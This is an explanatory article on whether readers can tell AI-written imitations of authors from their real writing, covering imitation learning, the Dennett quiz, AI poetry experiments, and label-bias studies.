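# Can readers tell AI imitations of an author from the author's own writing, and what does this show about imitation learning?

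## Background: how a model learns to imitate an author, and how detection is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns to write mostly by predicting text that people have written. It can produce a page in the style of a named novelist or philosopher in seconds. Since the early 2020s, researchers have shown readers such pages alongside pages by the author or by other people, and counted how often the readers can tell which is which. These experiments bear on how much of an author a machine can copy and on what a system learns when it is trained to imitate people.

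A pastiche is a new text written in the recognisable style of a particular author. The word long implied a lack of invention, but Dinu, Florescu and Dinu, in *Analyzing Large Language Models' pastiche ability*, describe its present sense as open borrowing, usually in tribute. Parody imitates in order to comment or mock, and forgery in order to deceive people about who wrote the text. Whether a text is a pastiche or a forgery therefore depends on what readers know about who wrote it, and the text itself may not show which it is. For example, the Romanian novelist Mateiu Caragiale left a novel unfinished when he died in 1936. In the 1970s a continuation circulated in Romanian literary circles, and for a short time people thought it might be his, until the writer Radu Albala revealed that he had written it. Readers in a blind experiment also judge a text without knowing who wrote it.

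### Next-token prediction as imitation

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each token in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage, so a model that predicts the next token also defines a probability distribution over texts.

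In training, the model runs through human text and at each position incurs a penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (in natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training loss is the average of these penalties:

L = −(1/T) Σ log q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, q is the model's probability, and T is the number of tokens in the training text. An optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower L on a small batch of text, then repeats with another batch.

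Suppose that after a certain opening, writers continue with "sea" seven times in ten and with "harbour" three times in ten. A model that gives the two words 0.7 and 0.3 pays 0.61 on average. A model that backs the favourite with 0.9 and 0.1 pays 0.76, and one that splits evenly pays 0.69. No pair of numbers does better than the writers' own frequencies. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the general result for whole passages. If p(x) is the frequency with which the writers produce passage x, the expected loss per passage splits in two:

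−Σ p(x) log q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The entropy H(p) reflects how varied the writers' texts are and doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q) is zero when the model's distribution of texts equals the writers' and positive otherwise. Training can therefore reduce only the divergence, and doing so moves the model's distribution toward the writers'.

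Training does not make the model match human writing exactly, because a corpus is a finite sample and, in general, no setting of the parameters reproduces human writing exactly. The divergence is also asymmetric. It penalizes a model heavily for ruling out text that writers do produce, and much less for giving a little probability to text they never would. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry with the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. In pastiche, a model can therefore cover all of an author's habits and still occasionally produce a sentence the author would not have written.

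Predicting human text in this way is a form of imitation learning, which *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines as emulating an expert's sequence of decisions from demonstrations, without a reward signal. Its simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains a system to predict the expert's next action. For language, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the demonstrators are whoever wrote the corpus (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

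A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is that the model is trained to continue human text but has to continue its own text when it writes. A small departure gives it a context slightly unlike anything in the training data, so its next prediction is likely to be worse, and errors can accumulate over a long passage. Foster and colleagues think researchers have overrated this problem. They prove that a learner trained with the logarithmic loss does not necessarily need more demonstrations for longer tasks, given limits on the total reward and on the complexity of the candidate models. Their main proofs also assume that one of the candidates matches the expert exactly, and according to Aboulalaâ, none does for language. It is therefore unsettled how well a model can sustain an imitation over a whole book, and tests on short passages cannot settle it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025),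 for instance, capped their passages at 450 words in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

### From many writers to one assistant, and back to one author

Pretraining applies this loss to a vast collection of books, articles, code and web pages. The resulting base model has no single writing style. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting how a forum thread continues means modelling the people in it, including their goals, personalities and ways of writing. Roughly speaking, the opening of a document determines which of many writers the base model imitates.

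Few people use base models. Developers put them through post-training, which trains the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and makes the kinds of answer that raters prefer more likely. Marks and colleagues describe this as refining one character, the Assistant, from the many available after pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that description is. Many readers now recognise the Assistant's style, which is polished, hedged, affirming and very regular in structure.

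Several groups have measured the shift. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings in five genres, and kept only continuations close in length to the human one. Pangram, a detector trained to judge whether a person or a model wrote a text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Because a detector score is only indirect evidence of distance from human writing, they also measured the length of the stretches each continuation shared with a large body of text from before 2023. In every genre, human continuations shared the longest stretches and post-trained models' continuations shared the shortest. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of small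 models through post-training and found that their short stories became more predictable at each stage.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found the same effect outside prose. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments, using records from about 208,000 participants. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation for models trained to follow instructions, but it had widened from one generation of the Qwen models to the next. Centaur, a model with further training on records of human behaviour, was an exception. It predicted people better than its base model did on tasks it had not seen. The loss seems to come from what post-training aims at, and further training toward human behaviour can reverse it. So when readers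 detect an assistant's imitation of a novelist, they may be recognising the assistant's own style rather than a failure of imitation learning.

There are two ways to make such a model imitate one author. In-context prompting puts instructions and writing samples in the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. Chakrabarty and colleagues supplied twenty excerpts from across an author's work, a description of the author's style and voice, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Fine-tuning continues the training on the author's works, with the same loss as in pretraining, but the p in the equation above now stands for that one person's writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cut each author's books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had a model describe what happens in each excerpt, and trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, to turn the description back into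 the excerpt. Fine-tuning can overwrite the assistant's habits, which still affect the output when the model is only prompted. In both conditions, the model received the content of the passage and did not have to invent it.

### Wording, content choices and intent

That makes the job a good deal smaller, since deciding what to say is part of writing. Take a scene in which a woman visits her brother and finds that he has sold the family piano. One telling might run:

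> The piano was gone. Four dents in the carpet. Tom made tea and asked his sister about the drive.

And another:

> Where the piano had stood for thirty years there remained only four small hollows in the carpet, and Tom, who had filled the kettle before his sister could take off her coat, wished to know whether the roads had been bad.

The two tellings differ in almost everything that stylometry counts, such as common words, sentence length and punctuation, but their content choices are nearly the same. Both open on the gap in the room and go on to the tea, and in neither does anyone mention the sale. Another writer might have had Tom confess at the door, or begun with the removal men, and could still have used the clipped sentences of the first telling. The writer may also have an intent that the text doesn't state, such as letting Tom's guilt show in his fussing. Readers infer this intent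 from the content choices and can get it wrong, for example by concluding that Tom simply doesn't care.

Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, separate wording from content in much the same way. They call an author's claims, events and organisation "ideas", following a psychological account of writing that separates planning from putting the plan into prose. To isolate the ideas, they use a language model to reduce a document to an outline, in which each item pairs a role, such as "event account" or "evaluation", with a short description. A model then paraphrases the outline to remove leftover phrasing. They trained a detector on such outlines, and its results depend mostly on where the plan came from, regardless of who wrote the sentences, so the distinction is usable in practice. The distinction is less clear in fiction. An outline of the piano scene could easily keep "piano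 missing" and omit the four dents, even though choosing to mention the dents is as much a decision about what to say as about how to say it.

Intent is harder for a model to learn and for a researcher to study. The training loss contains no term for it. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a writer's goals leave traces in the text, so a model that infers those goals will predict the next word better. Training can therefore produce representations of intent, in a narrow sense, even though the model sees only documents and never the writer's state of mind. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) could tell from the internal activity of six models whether the sender of a message wanted something recognised or evaluated, but three of the six did not act on that distinction by default. These were simple intents in messages to a model, much simpler than a novelist's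 reasons for leaving a sale unmentioned. Still, the result separates representing an intent from acting on it, and a model imitating an author has to do both.

### What a reader's answer measures

Most of the experiments use forced choice, in which the reader sees several texts and must pick one. A reader who guesses will be right at the chance rate, which is one divided by the number of options. Strasser (2023), in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models*, describes a test in which readers tried to pick the philosopher Daniel Dennett's own answer to a question from five options, four of them written by a model. The chance rate in that test is 20%. In another experiment that Strasser reviews, participants judged whether a person or a machine had written each text, so the chance rate is 50%. Scores from the two designs can't be compared directly, because someone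 who guesses at ten questions will get at least five right about 62% of the time with two options and about 3% of the time with five.

Another drawback of judging texts one at a time is that the answers depend partly on how suspicious the reader is in general. A participant who answers "human" every time will be right about every human text and wrong about every machine text. Asking readers to pick the genuine text from a set removes this bias, but it also tells them that exactly one text is genuine, which they would seldom know outside the laboratory. A score well below chance is also informative, because readers who reliably pick the imitation can perceive a difference between the texts but are wrong about which one is the author's.

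Researchers also ask readers different questions. Some ask which text the author wrote. Others ask which is closer to the author's style, which measures stylistic fidelity, or which is better. Only the question about authorship has a correct answer. On the other two, an even split might mean that readers noticed no difference, or that they noticed one and disagreed about it. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about style and quality separately, and showed a passage by the real author only to readers judging style. A reader may choose different texts for different questions. For example, a reader may find an imitation closer to the author's usual style than a page on which the author tried something new, or may recognize the imitation at once and still like it more.

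Experiments also differ in the human text they compare with the model's imitation. The Dennett test used the author's own work, which is the most direct check on whether a model can pass for a particular person. Chakrabarty and colleagues used passages by graduate writing students imitating the same authors. A model that wins this comparison is the better imitator of the two, but the author's own writing might still have beaten both. Human imitators also leave traces of their own style. When Dinu and colleagues had a stylometric classifier choose between Caragiale, Albala and a set of language models, it attributed Albala's continuation to Albala, though with a probability of only 57%. Other experiments use unrelated human writing, such as the stories, news articles and recipes in the human-or-machine test that Strasser reviews, which a model can pass by sounding human without resembling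 a particular author.

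## Daniel Dennett against a model trained on his books

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who wrote technical papers and popular books about consciousness, free will and the mind for more than fifty years. In 2022 he let a small group of researchers train a language model on his writing, then answered the same questions as the model so that readers could try to tell the two apart. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the results. The model was a version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and has since replaced. It was a text predictor that had not gone through post-training, so readers couldn't have recognized its answers by the polished style of today's assistants.

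### From the books to the quiz

In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles, about three million tokens. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, cut the text into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), and trained the model to produce each piece from an empty prompt, going through the whole collection four times. Unlike the models that Chakrabarty and colleagues trained, the Dennett model received only a question and had to generate both a position and the sentences expressing it, so the quiz tested its choice of content as well as its wording.

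Dennett wrote a short paragraph in reply to each of ten questions, on topics such as God, free will, animal pain and the work of the philosopher David Chalmers. The researchers then gave the model each question, laid out as an interview in which Dennett was about to speak. Schwitzgebel (2022), in his blog post *Results*, says the team selected the model's answers by mechanical rules. They cut each answer at the first full stop after it came within five words of the length of Dennett's. They discarded about a third of the answers because they were too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", and kept the first four that remained for each question. They also made quotation marks and dashes uniform so that readers couldn't use them to identify Dennett's answers.

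Matching the answers' lengths and tidying their punctuation removed clues that readers normally have. Keeping the first four usable answers, good or bad, made the model easier to catch than if someone had picked the best of many. A reader of the blog suggested that experts might have done barely better than chance against a hand-picked quarter of the answers. Schwitzgebel agreed that their score would fall but doubted it would fall that far.

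### How often readers found Dennett

The quiz had 425 participants. Twenty-five were experts on Dennett's work whom he or Strasser had nominated. Another 302 came from Schwitzgebel's blog. Of these, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64% had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The other 98 were college graduates from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They answered five questions instead of ten. Few of them were likely to know Dennett, so their instructions were to find the answer by "a well known philosopher".

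Strasser and Schwitzgebel had predicted that the experts would get at least 80% right, but the experts averaged 51%, where guessing would give 20%. The best expert identified nine of Dennett's ten answers, and most identified between three and eight. Blog readers averaged 48%, so specialist knowledge of Dennett added little to a good philosophical education. The Prolific group averaged 1.2 out of five, or 24%, even though they were offered a bonus for three correct answers.

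Many experiments offer two texts instead of five, and comparing them with this one requires a common scale. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to model how people pick a faint signal out of noise, provides one. It supposes that each answer leaves the reader with an impression of how much it sounds like Dennett, that these impressions scatter along a bell curve, and that the reader picks the answer with the strongest impression. The quantity d′ is the distance between the average impression that genuine answers make and the average that machine answers make, in standard deviations. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the probability of a correct choice among M options:

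P = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. The integral covers every strength x the genuine answer's impression might have, and weights each by the chance that all the other impressions are weaker. With five options, a score of 51% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.05. With two options, the formula reduces to Φ(d′/√2), which gives 77% for the same d′.

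| Group | Participants | Correct, five options | Equivalent with two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts, as predicted | – | 80% | 93% |
| Dennett experts | 25 | 51% | 77% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% | 75% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 24% | 54% |

The conversion assumes that the impressions are independent and, as Knoblauch notes in *d' for m-alternative Forced-choice*, that the reader is unbiased, for example not favoring the first answer on the list. It also treats all questions as equally hard, but the experts' success ranged from 20% on one question to 80% on another. If they had scored 20% on half the questions and 80% on the other half, converting the two halves separately would give an average of 71%, whereas converting the overall 50% gives 76%. If experts instead either knew the answer or guessed at random, 51% with five options would correspond to only 69% with two.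 The experts' 77% is therefore rough and may be several points too high.

After each guess, experts and blog readers also rated how much each of the five answers resembled something Dennett might say. On a scale from one to five, experts gave his answers 3.5 on average and the machine's 2.3. The ratings are not independent evidence, since the raters had just guessed which answer was his, but they suggest that the typical machine answer was much less like Dennett than the one people mistook for his.

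A model that had memorised its training text could have fooled the experts by quoting Dennett. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) reports two checks for this. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found 5% overall similarity between the machine answers and everything it searched, and marked no passage as similar to the training texts. A search for exact matches with those texts found five strings of seven or more words and sixteen strings of six words, all of them book titles or stock phrases. One of the longer strings, "figure out what it ought to do", comes from a machine answer that no expert chose.

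### The robot question

That answer was a response to the question on which the experts did worst. The question began "Could we ever build a robot that has beliefs?" and then asked whether humans differ in some important way from a chess-playing machine, which people say has beliefs as a convenient fiction. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and can't act on them. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still the old-fashioned way, which is to "have a baby".

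Five of the 25 experts picked this answer. Eleven picked the model's answer that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, with Rodney Brooks's work at MIT as the example. Eight picked its answer that the difference between a chess computer and a person has nothing to do with special internal representations. Schwitzgebel later found that he had cut this second machine answer in the wrong place, leaving it longer than the rules allowed, which may have helped it a little. One expert picked a third machine answer.

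The experts had a good reason for their mistakes. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett was known for the view that to have beliefs and desires is simply to behave in ways people can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires and assuming rationality. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A chess program qualifies, because its next move is easiest to predict by supposing that it believes its queen is under threat and wants to protect it. He also liked to mention Brooks's robots. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) therefore argues that the model, which the team named DigiDan, expressed the views in Dennett's books more faithfully than Dennett himself did. Late in life Dennett became much more sceptical about AI and warned against "counterfeit people", but those warnings take up a small part of his work, and training pulls a model toward what is common in the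 corpus.

Dennett may not have changed his view as much as this account implies. Soon after the quiz, he told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added another sentence to his answer, because he still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, whose moves one can predict from the intentional stance. Perhaps he had only left this view out of a short, joking reply. If so, the eleven experts chose the wrong text but were fairly close to what he thought. Their answers still count as errors in a forced-choice test, which scores only whether they identified the text he wrote.

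### Content better than style

In the same post, Schwitzgebel also remarks that the model captured Dennett's content better than his style and lacked the wit and sparkle of his prose. The usual complaint about language models is the reverse, that they pick up an author's manner and miss the substance. The answers to the free-will question are consistent with Schwitzgebel's impression. Dennett answered that anyone who asks for reasons and weighs them is already showing the kind of freedom worth having, and that a person who lost it would have to be institutionalised. Eleven of the 25 experts instead chose a machine answer that called the question huge and complex and began to distinguish types of freedom. This is a standard opening for compatibilists, who hold that free will can exist in a world governed by cause and effect. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the answer suited his views,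 but it contained no jokes.

The wording also gave readers a cue, since six of the eight machine answers to the robot and free-will questions contain the phrase "I think" and neither of Dennett's does. One commenter on the blog reported scoring eight out of ten partly by ruling out every answer with that phrase. The experts who chose the machine's answers on these two questions evidently judged by the position taken and overlooked the wording. Some commenters recognised Dennett by his joke about the baby, while another thought a computer glitch had tacked it on.

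How far the remark overturns the usual complaint depends on what counts as content. Schwitzgebel uses the word to mean the positions Dennett was known for. But answering a question about robots with a joke about babies, or turning a question about free will back on the person asking it, is also a choice about what to say, because Dennett could have done the same thing in completely different words. In that sense the model missed some of Dennett's content choices as well as his style. It reproduced opinions he had published many times.

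The model did not reliably reproduce Dennett's views. In the pilot work, Strasser and colleagues asked it four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness, meaning felt experience. Two answers leaned toward yes and two toward no. Dennett thought the term misleading, so a faithful answer could have accepted conscious machines in principle while objecting to the phrase, but none of the four did this. Dennett told Vice, in *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, that most of the quiz answers were "pretty good", a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong, and a few of the best said things he would sign on to.

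The remark about style is one researcher's impression three years later, and the team did not measure style and content separately. Work on newer models suggests that style and content should each be broken into parts. *TwinVoice* (2025), a benchmark for models that imitate particular people, finds models relatively strong on word choice and consistency of opinion, and weaker on tone and recalling personal details. The Dennett model's answers fit that pattern fairly well.

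### Fidelity and novelty

If the robot answer was a mistake, at least two changes to training might prevent it. A commenter on the 2025 post proposed giving more weight to recent texts, or labelling every text with its date so that the model could place each view in its period. Schwitzgebel thought the weighting was feasible, but said that relying heavily on a few late works would leave the model with little to learn from and could make its output strange or unstable. He attributed much of DigiDan's success to how much Dennett had written.

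The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman offered a different diagnosis. He argued that Dennett changed his mind by thinking further, so a replica would have to question itself to follow him. Schwitzgebel found this plausible and, using Dennett's own terms, said that GPT-3 was neither a "Popperian" reasoner, which learns by testing hypotheses, nor a "Gregorian" one, which builds and uses tools for thinking. If it had been Gregorian and free to develop, it might have reached Dennett's later conclusion by itself. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so this remedy is now easy to try. It could fail in a new way, though, because a model that starts from Dennett's premises and reasons well may reach conclusions that Dennett never did.

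Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty. A perfectly faithful replica could only quote the person it imitates, while one with too much novelty gives random or generic answers that no longer sound like that person. Sharma compares a good replica to a restaurant guide that suggests new places similar to the ones a customer already likes, with a setting for how adventurous the suggestions should be.

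Such a dial could not be temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Strasser and colleagues mostly left it at OpenAI's default of 0.7. Lowering it to 0.4 and 0.25 made the model more predictable but no closer to Dennett. The answers seemed to become blander and more evasive, often opening with a statement that the question had no easy answer.

The trade-off also affects how to score a replica. Asking Dennett ten questions tests whether a model agrees with what he happened to say in 2022. He knew his answers would appear beside a machine's, and Schwitzgebel concedes that this might have influenced them. A model could fail this test while agreeing with his books, or match his late opinions while contradicting most of what he had published. Whoever builds a replica has to decide whether it should match the books or the late opinions before anyone can judge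 whether it has failed.

### Newer replicas of real people

Nobody appears to have repeated the quiz with a newer model. The researchers deleted the original model, DigiDan, after Dennett's death, as their agreement with him required, according to Karpus and Strasser (2025) in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*. Researchers could still give a current model the same ten questions, but its training data may include the quiz and its solutions, which have been online since 2022.

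A rerun in the same format would also have the same limits. Each of the five answers was a single short paragraph, and readers could not ask follow-up questions. Schwitzgebel insisted in 2022 that the quiz was not a Turing test, and he had no doubt that experts who could converse with the model at length would soon have identified it. No person tried to write like Dennett either, so the quiz can't show whether a good student of his would have fooled more experts than GPT-3 did.

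In most later tests of AI replicas of scholars, the judges knew they were assessing an AI. In *The Relic Condition* (2026), senior academics rated how well bots built from two scholars' published work reviewed papers, supervised students and lectured. Häyry (2025), in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, describes interviewing an AI version of the philosopher Peter Singer, whom he knows personally. The answers were close to what he would expect Singer to say, except that they tended to avoid confrontation at crucial points, and Singer had the same impression. This resembles the Dennett result, where the model also gave familiar views without the philosopher's sharpness, but here the only judges were Singer and an acquaintance, and both knew the answers came from an AI.

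Philosophers are also unusually easy to copy, because they publish their opinions on the questions a tester is likely to ask. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) cites 19 studies of "digital twins", models given more than 500 survey answers from each participant. The twins' responses to new questions correlated only weakly with the participants' own, at 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement.

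Wellyanto and colleagues also ran a live test, which the Dennett quiz did not include. They built a system that could search ten years of one team member's private messages. Twenty of that person's friends and colleagues then chatted for up to ten minutes with two hidden partners about a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. When the partners were the real person and the system, participants identified the person in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). When the partners were the system and another friend pretending to be the person, participants took the system for the real person in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The 65% is below the 77% estimated for Dennett's experts, but with so few rounds the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 43% and 82%.

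## General readers and imitations of famous poets and storytellers

People who knew philosophy well picked out Dennett's own answer about half the time, while the Prolific participants did little better than chance. Most tests of literary imitation have relied on readers like the Prolific participants, who know little about the author being imitated. Brian Porter and the philosopher Edouard Machery ran the best-known of these tests, published in 2024 as *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. The two claims in the title, about recognising poems and about liking them, come from separate experiments.

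### Ten poets and ChatGPT-3.5

Porter and Machery chose ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the living poet Dorothea Lasky, and took five fairly short, lesser-known poems by each. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced, for short poems "in the style of" each poet and kept the first five, good or bad. The computer scientist Davis (2024) read all hundred poems and describes the procedure in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. In the guessing experiment, each participant learned the name of one poet, read that poet's five poems and the five imitations, and guessed which were which. The experiment had 1,634 participants, according to Smithsonian magazine.

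They were right slightly less than half the time. Between them they made 16,340 judgements, and if all of them had guessed, the total would typically have strayed from 50% by only about 0.4 of a percentage point. Even a small shortfall is therefore hard to put down to luck. It also shows which way the mistakes ran. Let h be the share of human poems that readers called human, and a the share of AI poems that they called human. Since half the poems were real,

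share correct = (h + 1 − a) / 2

and this falls below one half only if a is larger than h. Readers, in other words, called ChatGPT's poems human more often than they called the poets' own poems human. Machery's phrase for this, in Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025), is that AI poems are now "more human than human".

In the second experiment, participants rated ten of the hundred poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on fourteen qualities that included beauty, rhythm, originality, wit and overall quality. They tended to prefer the AI poems.

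Porter and Machery explain both results by the simplicity of the imitations. ChatGPT's poems state a mood or a theme plainly, so people who seldom read poetry can enjoy them at once. The real poems, such as T. S. Eliot's, are harder. When participants gave reasons for their guesses, they wrote some version of "doesn't make sense" more often about the human poems. PsyPost quotes the researchers' conclusion that readers "misinterpret the complexity of human poems as incoherence generated by AI".

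Davis, who thinks the AI poems are dreadful, accepts this account of why people liked them. He also points out that the choice of poets probably mattered, and that readers might have liked Longfellow, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more. An experiment with such poets would test the explanation well, because if it is right, human poems that are easy to follow should lose most of their disadvantage. So far the evidence for it is largely what participants wrote about their own guesses.

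### How different the poems were

The AI and human poems differed in form, but the readers did not know which forms suggested AI. Davis found that a crude rule separates most of the poems. It assigns a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule is right about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones. The human poems it gets wrong are Shakespeare's five sonnets and one poem by Allen Ginsberg. Davis wrote the rule after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy, but when he applied it to 702 poems in an anthology of English verse, it wrongly flagged only 15%.

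The poems were poor imitations. Apart from the Shakespeare imitations, which are all sonnets, Davis saw no resemblance to the poets' characteristic styles. Walt Whitman is known for long unrhymed lines, but ChatGPT's imitations of him are in rhymed quatrains. The mood is often roughly right, though. The Whitman poems are expansive, the Plath poems pained, and the Ginsberg poems sound like a rebel in 1950s Greenwich Village. Davis compares the imitator to a bad poet who had never read the originals but "had read a one-sentence summary of what they were like". ChatGPT thus captured a little of the poets' usual subjects and almost nothing of their style. Schwitzgebel had a similar impression of the Dennett model, although that model had been trained on Dennett's books and ChatGPT was given only a one-line request.

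Three of the "AI" poems contain the poets' own writing. One of the five Chaucer poems is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with some lines missing, one Dickinson poem begins with a whole stanza of hers, and one Byron poem opens with his most famous line. A participant who recognised the Chaucer and called it human was marked wrong. Three poems in a hundred cannot change the total much, but they lower the scores of the readers who know the poets.

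### Earlier tests

In 2020 readers still preferred the human poems. In *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, Köbis and Mossink (2020) gave GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, the first two lines of poems by Maya Angelou, Hermann Hesse and other professionals and had it write the rest. They didn't tell GPT-2 to imitate anyone, so any resemblance to the poet had to come from those two lines. They showed one group of readers the attempts they thought best and another group attempts drawn at random. Readers saw ten pairs, each with an AI poem and the original, and could earn €0.50 for correctly identifying the original. On average, they identified it 6.55 times out of ten against the random attempts and 5.37 times against the hand-picked ones.

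Köbis and Mossink claim in their subtitle that people "cannot differentiate" AI poems from human ones, but the evidence is thin for the hand-picked poems. By their own analysis, the readers' score was only 1.79 times as likely if they were guessing as if they had some skill. The effect of selection is much clearer, which makes Porter and Machery's result more striking, because nobody had weeded out ChatGPT's failures. Köbis and Mossink also asked 384 other readers which poem they liked better, and these readers chose the original in 65% of comparisons.

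In *The Pure Poet*, Gunser, Gottschling and colleagues (2022) had people with a professional background in literature use GPT-2 to continue openings of German texts by Franz Kafka, Friedrich Hölderlin, Robert Gernhardt and Paul Celan. They could change at most a quarter of the words. Then 302 readers judged these continuations and the original writers' own, one text at a time. The readers correctly identified 66% of the originals and 60% of the AI continuations. They also found the originals better written, more interesting and more aesthetic.

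Judging texts singly is harder than comparing two, so these figures must be converted before they can be compared with Köbis and Mossink's. Readers called 66.5% of the originals and 40.2% of the AI texts original. Under the bell-curve model used for the Dennett quiz, this is a difference of 0.67 standard deviations (d′), which corresponds to 68% correct with two texts side by side. Even with human help, GPT-2's texts were about as easy to detect here as its randomly selected imitations of Angelou and Hesse. Another 120 readers compared the AI continuations with ones that the same literary professionals had written without the tool. They correctly identified 60% of the human texts and 58% of the AI ones, and they too rated the human texts higher.

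With GPT-4, the share of correct answers fell below half. For *Simulating H.P. Lovecraft horror literature with the ChatGPT large language model*, Garrido-Merchán, Arroyo-Barrigüete and Gozalo-Brihuela (2023) condensed about sixty scholarly works on the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft into a 3,341-word prompt covering his invented towns, gods, epithets and use of smells and sounds. GPT-4 then wrote a companion to his story "The Call of Cthulhu", following a plot the researchers supplied. The researchers showed 301 university students a 140-word sample of the real story, then two 70-word passages, one by Lovecraft and one by GPT-4. The students correctly identified Lovecraft's passage 43% of the time, and 48% with a second pair.

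Garrido-Merchán and colleagues conclude that the students could not tell the passages apart, but they tested only whether scores were above chance. If all 301 students had guessed, a score at least as far from half as the 43% on the first pair, in either direction, would occur in about one in ninety surveys. The students therefore probably noticed a difference on that pair and tended to take GPT-4's writing for Lovecraft's. Every student saw different passages, so a single odd excerpt can't explain the result. Perhaps GPT-4, working from a list of Lovecraft's habits, packed more of them into 70 words than he did. The researchers had to correct its tendency to write overly ornate prose, and still reminded it in the plot instructions not to force the style.

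| Test | How the AI text came about | Readers | Correct (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and Mossink | GPT-2, random attempts | 89 | 65.5% |
| Köbis and Mossink | GPT-2, hand-picked attempts | 96 | 53.7% |
| Gunser and colleagues, against originals | GPT-2 with human selection and editing | 302 | 63.1% |
| Garrido-Merchán and colleagues | GPT-4 with a long expert prompt | 301 | 43%, then 48% |
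| Porter and Machery | ChatGPT-3.5, first attempts | 1,634 | just under 50% |

The scores drop as the models improve, but the task and the length of the texts also changed. The models wrote continuations in the GPT-2 experiments and imitations in the later ones, and a 70-word passage gives a reader much less evidence than a whole poem or short story.

### What happens when readers know, or think they know, who wrote a text

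In 1947 the French writer Raymond Queneau published *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in ninety-nine styles. A man boards a bus, argues with another passenger, and later gets advice from a friend about his overcoat. The book suits an experiment on style because the events stay the same while the wording changes. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took thirty versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. They gave GPT-4 the plainest version and had it rewrite the story in the same thirty styles, including a sonnet, a dream and Cockney.

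In the experiment, 556 people saw pairs of these texts and chose the one that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors' names and no mention of AI. A second group saw correct labels, and a third saw swapped labels. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

| How often judges chose GPT-4's text | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
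| Labels swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version slightly more often than Queneau's. Swapping the labels on the same texts shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' choices by 34.3. Because both labels were swapped at once, the experiment can't separate a preference for the "human" label from a bias against the "AI" label. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the labels "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human", and found much the same bias.

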